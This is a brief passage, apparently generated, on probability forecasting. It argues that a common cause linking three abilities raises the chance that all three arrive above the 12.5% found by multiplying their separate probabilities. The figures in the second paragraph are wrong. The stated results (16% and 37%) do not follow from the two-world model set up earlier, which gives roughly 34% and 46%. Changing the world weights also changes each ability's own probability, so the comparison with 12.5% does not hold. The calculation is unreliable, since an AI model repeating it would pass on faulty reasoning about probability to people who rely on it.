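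Figures like 80% and 20% are guesses, and critics can object that calculating with them only makes a guess look scientific. They are too rough to justify the second decimal place of 0.26. But a planner who needs three abilities and has only their separate probabilities must assume something about how the abilities are linked. Multiplying the probabilities assumes there are no links, which is also a guess, though one that is easier to overlook.

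The size of the correction depends on the chances guessed for the two worlds. If they are 65% and 35%, the probability that all three abilities arrive is 16%. If they are 90% and 10%, it is 37%. Both are above the 12.5% from multiplying the abilities' separate probabilities, so a forecaster who believes in a common cause of this kind can be fairly confident that the correction is upward, but not about its size, and should report the range.
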